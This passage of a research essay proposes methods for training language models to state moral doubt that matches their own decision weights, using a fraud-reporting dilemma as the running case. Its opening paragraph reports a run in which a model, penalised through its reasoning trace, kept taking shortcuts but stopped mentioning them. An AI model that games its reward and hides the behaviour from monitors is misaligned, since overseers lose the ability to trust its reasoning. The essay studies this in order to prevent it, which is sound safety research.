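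Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the accidental penalty is the likely cause.

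A model penalised for saying "I'm torn" can also avoid the penalty by either no longer having the conflict or no longer mentioning it, and the second is probably easier to learn. If a developer penalised hedging because users found it tiresome, a drop in hedging would be very weak evidence that the conflicts had gone. The Gemini run concerned shortcuts rather than doubt, but in both cases the model is penalised for admitting something.

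A scoring rule is safer because it penalises too little doubt as well as too much. But it scores only the stated probability. A model with weights of +9 and −7 could state its 88% confidence accurately and still learn to leave out the child, because the score doesn't depend on how strong the losing side was.

It would also be wise to keep rewards for doubt away from the reasoning trace. *RL-ARC* (2026), a more recent method related to Damani and colleagues', trains with the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its final confidence figure. That may improve calibration, but a researcher could no longer treat the trace as an independent check on the answer.

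### A recipe for the fraud case

The first step would be to write several hundred families of dilemmas, including the fraud case. Within each family, the seriousness of the wrong and of the competing need would vary from trivial to severe. Some families should have strong reasons on one side only, and others should have weak reasons on both, to avoid the mistake of Cacioli's filter.

The researcher would then measure how much each consideration weighs in the choices of a frozen copy of the model. Suppose the copy recommends reporting in 55% of its answers, and in 93% when the child is half as ill. As log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "report" divided by the probability of "silence"), these are 0.2 and 2.6. Halving the illness adds 2.4, so the full illness contributes about −4.8. This assumes that half the illness has half the weight, which the researcher should check at several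 levels. If the copy almost always makes the same choice, counting answers is too coarse, and it would be better to read the probabilities directly or change the case so that the two choices are closer to equally likely.

Next come the target replies. The table compares them with the hedges that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would assign to a recommendation to report.

| Contributions | Hedge from choice frequency | Target reply |
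|---|---|---|
| +5, −4.8 | "Possible" | "Report it, but only just. There are strong reasons on both sides." |
| +0.1, −0.1 | "Possible" | "Report it, I suppose, though I see little reason to prefer either." |
| +9, −7 | "Very likely" | "Report it, though the child counts heavily against doing so." |
| +2, 0 | "Very likely" | "I lean towards reporting, and the child's illness doesn't change that." |

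Each target reply should start with a recommendation the model sampled. If the conflict is close and the model recommends silence, for example, the target would be "Keep quiet, but only just." The researcher would train only on the words after the recommendation, using many different phrasings, and then check that the model's choices hadn't shifted.

Two more copies of the model would serve as controls. One would be trained on the same replies, shuffled between dilemmas. The other would be trained to state more doubt the more evenly people divide on a dilemma, making it a good imitator by design.

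Few of these steps have a precedent on moral questions.

| Step | What researchers have tried it on |
|---|---|
| Matching hedges to repeated answers | Trivia only |
| Rewarding calibrated confidence | Factual, scientific, commonsense and maths questions only |
| Steering stated confidence towards a probe's estimate | Maths, trivia and general knowledge, with the calibration gain shown on maths |
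| Training reports of decision weights | Choices between things such as condos and refrigerators |
| Training stated doubt to follow a model's own moral weights | Apparently nothing |

### Telling accurate doubt from better imitation

Better scores on new versions of the fraud case wouldn't show much, because the model could have learned to state more doubt whenever the child is sicker. The tests have to use cases where the model weighs the considerations differently from how a sensible reader would expect.

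| Test | Doubt follows the model's weights | Doubt is a better imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas that divide people, but on which this model has strong reasons for one side only | Little doubt | A lot of doubt |
| Later training that makes the child count for less in the model's choices | Doubt falls | Doubt stays the same |
| Steering that turns down the child's influence | Doubt falls before the model has written its recommendation | Doubt stays the same |
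| A second model, trained on the same replies, predicts the first model's weights from the message | The second model does worse | The second model does as well |

The later training is probably the most informative of these tests. After the model has learned to state its doubt, the researcher would train it on examples that give only a choice, "report" or "silence", and never mention doubt. In these choices, the child counts for half as much as before. The model should then recommend reporting the fraud 93% of the time instead of 55%. If its replies also change from "only just" to something firmer, they reflect weights that didn't exist when the model learned to state its doubt. Plunkett and colleagues instilled their weights before training the reports, so their study doesn't include this test.

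If the replies stay the same, the model may be imitating, or the extra training may have damaged its ability to report. Dilemmas that don't involve children would help distinguish these explanations, since the model's reports on them should still be accurate.

The steering test could use a method that already works on moral dilemmas. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) adjusted how far a model favoured duty-based or consequence-based reasoning on real-life dilemmas, while largely preserving its general abilities. They didn't study stated doubt. A researcher could apply several levels of adjustment and check whether the model expresses the most doubt when the two kinds of reasoning are most evenly balanced.

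Harmless edits to a test message should not change the doubt the model states. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have published suitable instructions for making such edits. The instructions tell a language model to change one morally irrelevant detail, such as the time of day, or to delete one background sentence, and to alter no more than about a tenth of the text. Some test messages should also ask only for help with an email to the personnel department, because a model that describes the conflict accurately when asked about it may still leave it out otherwise.
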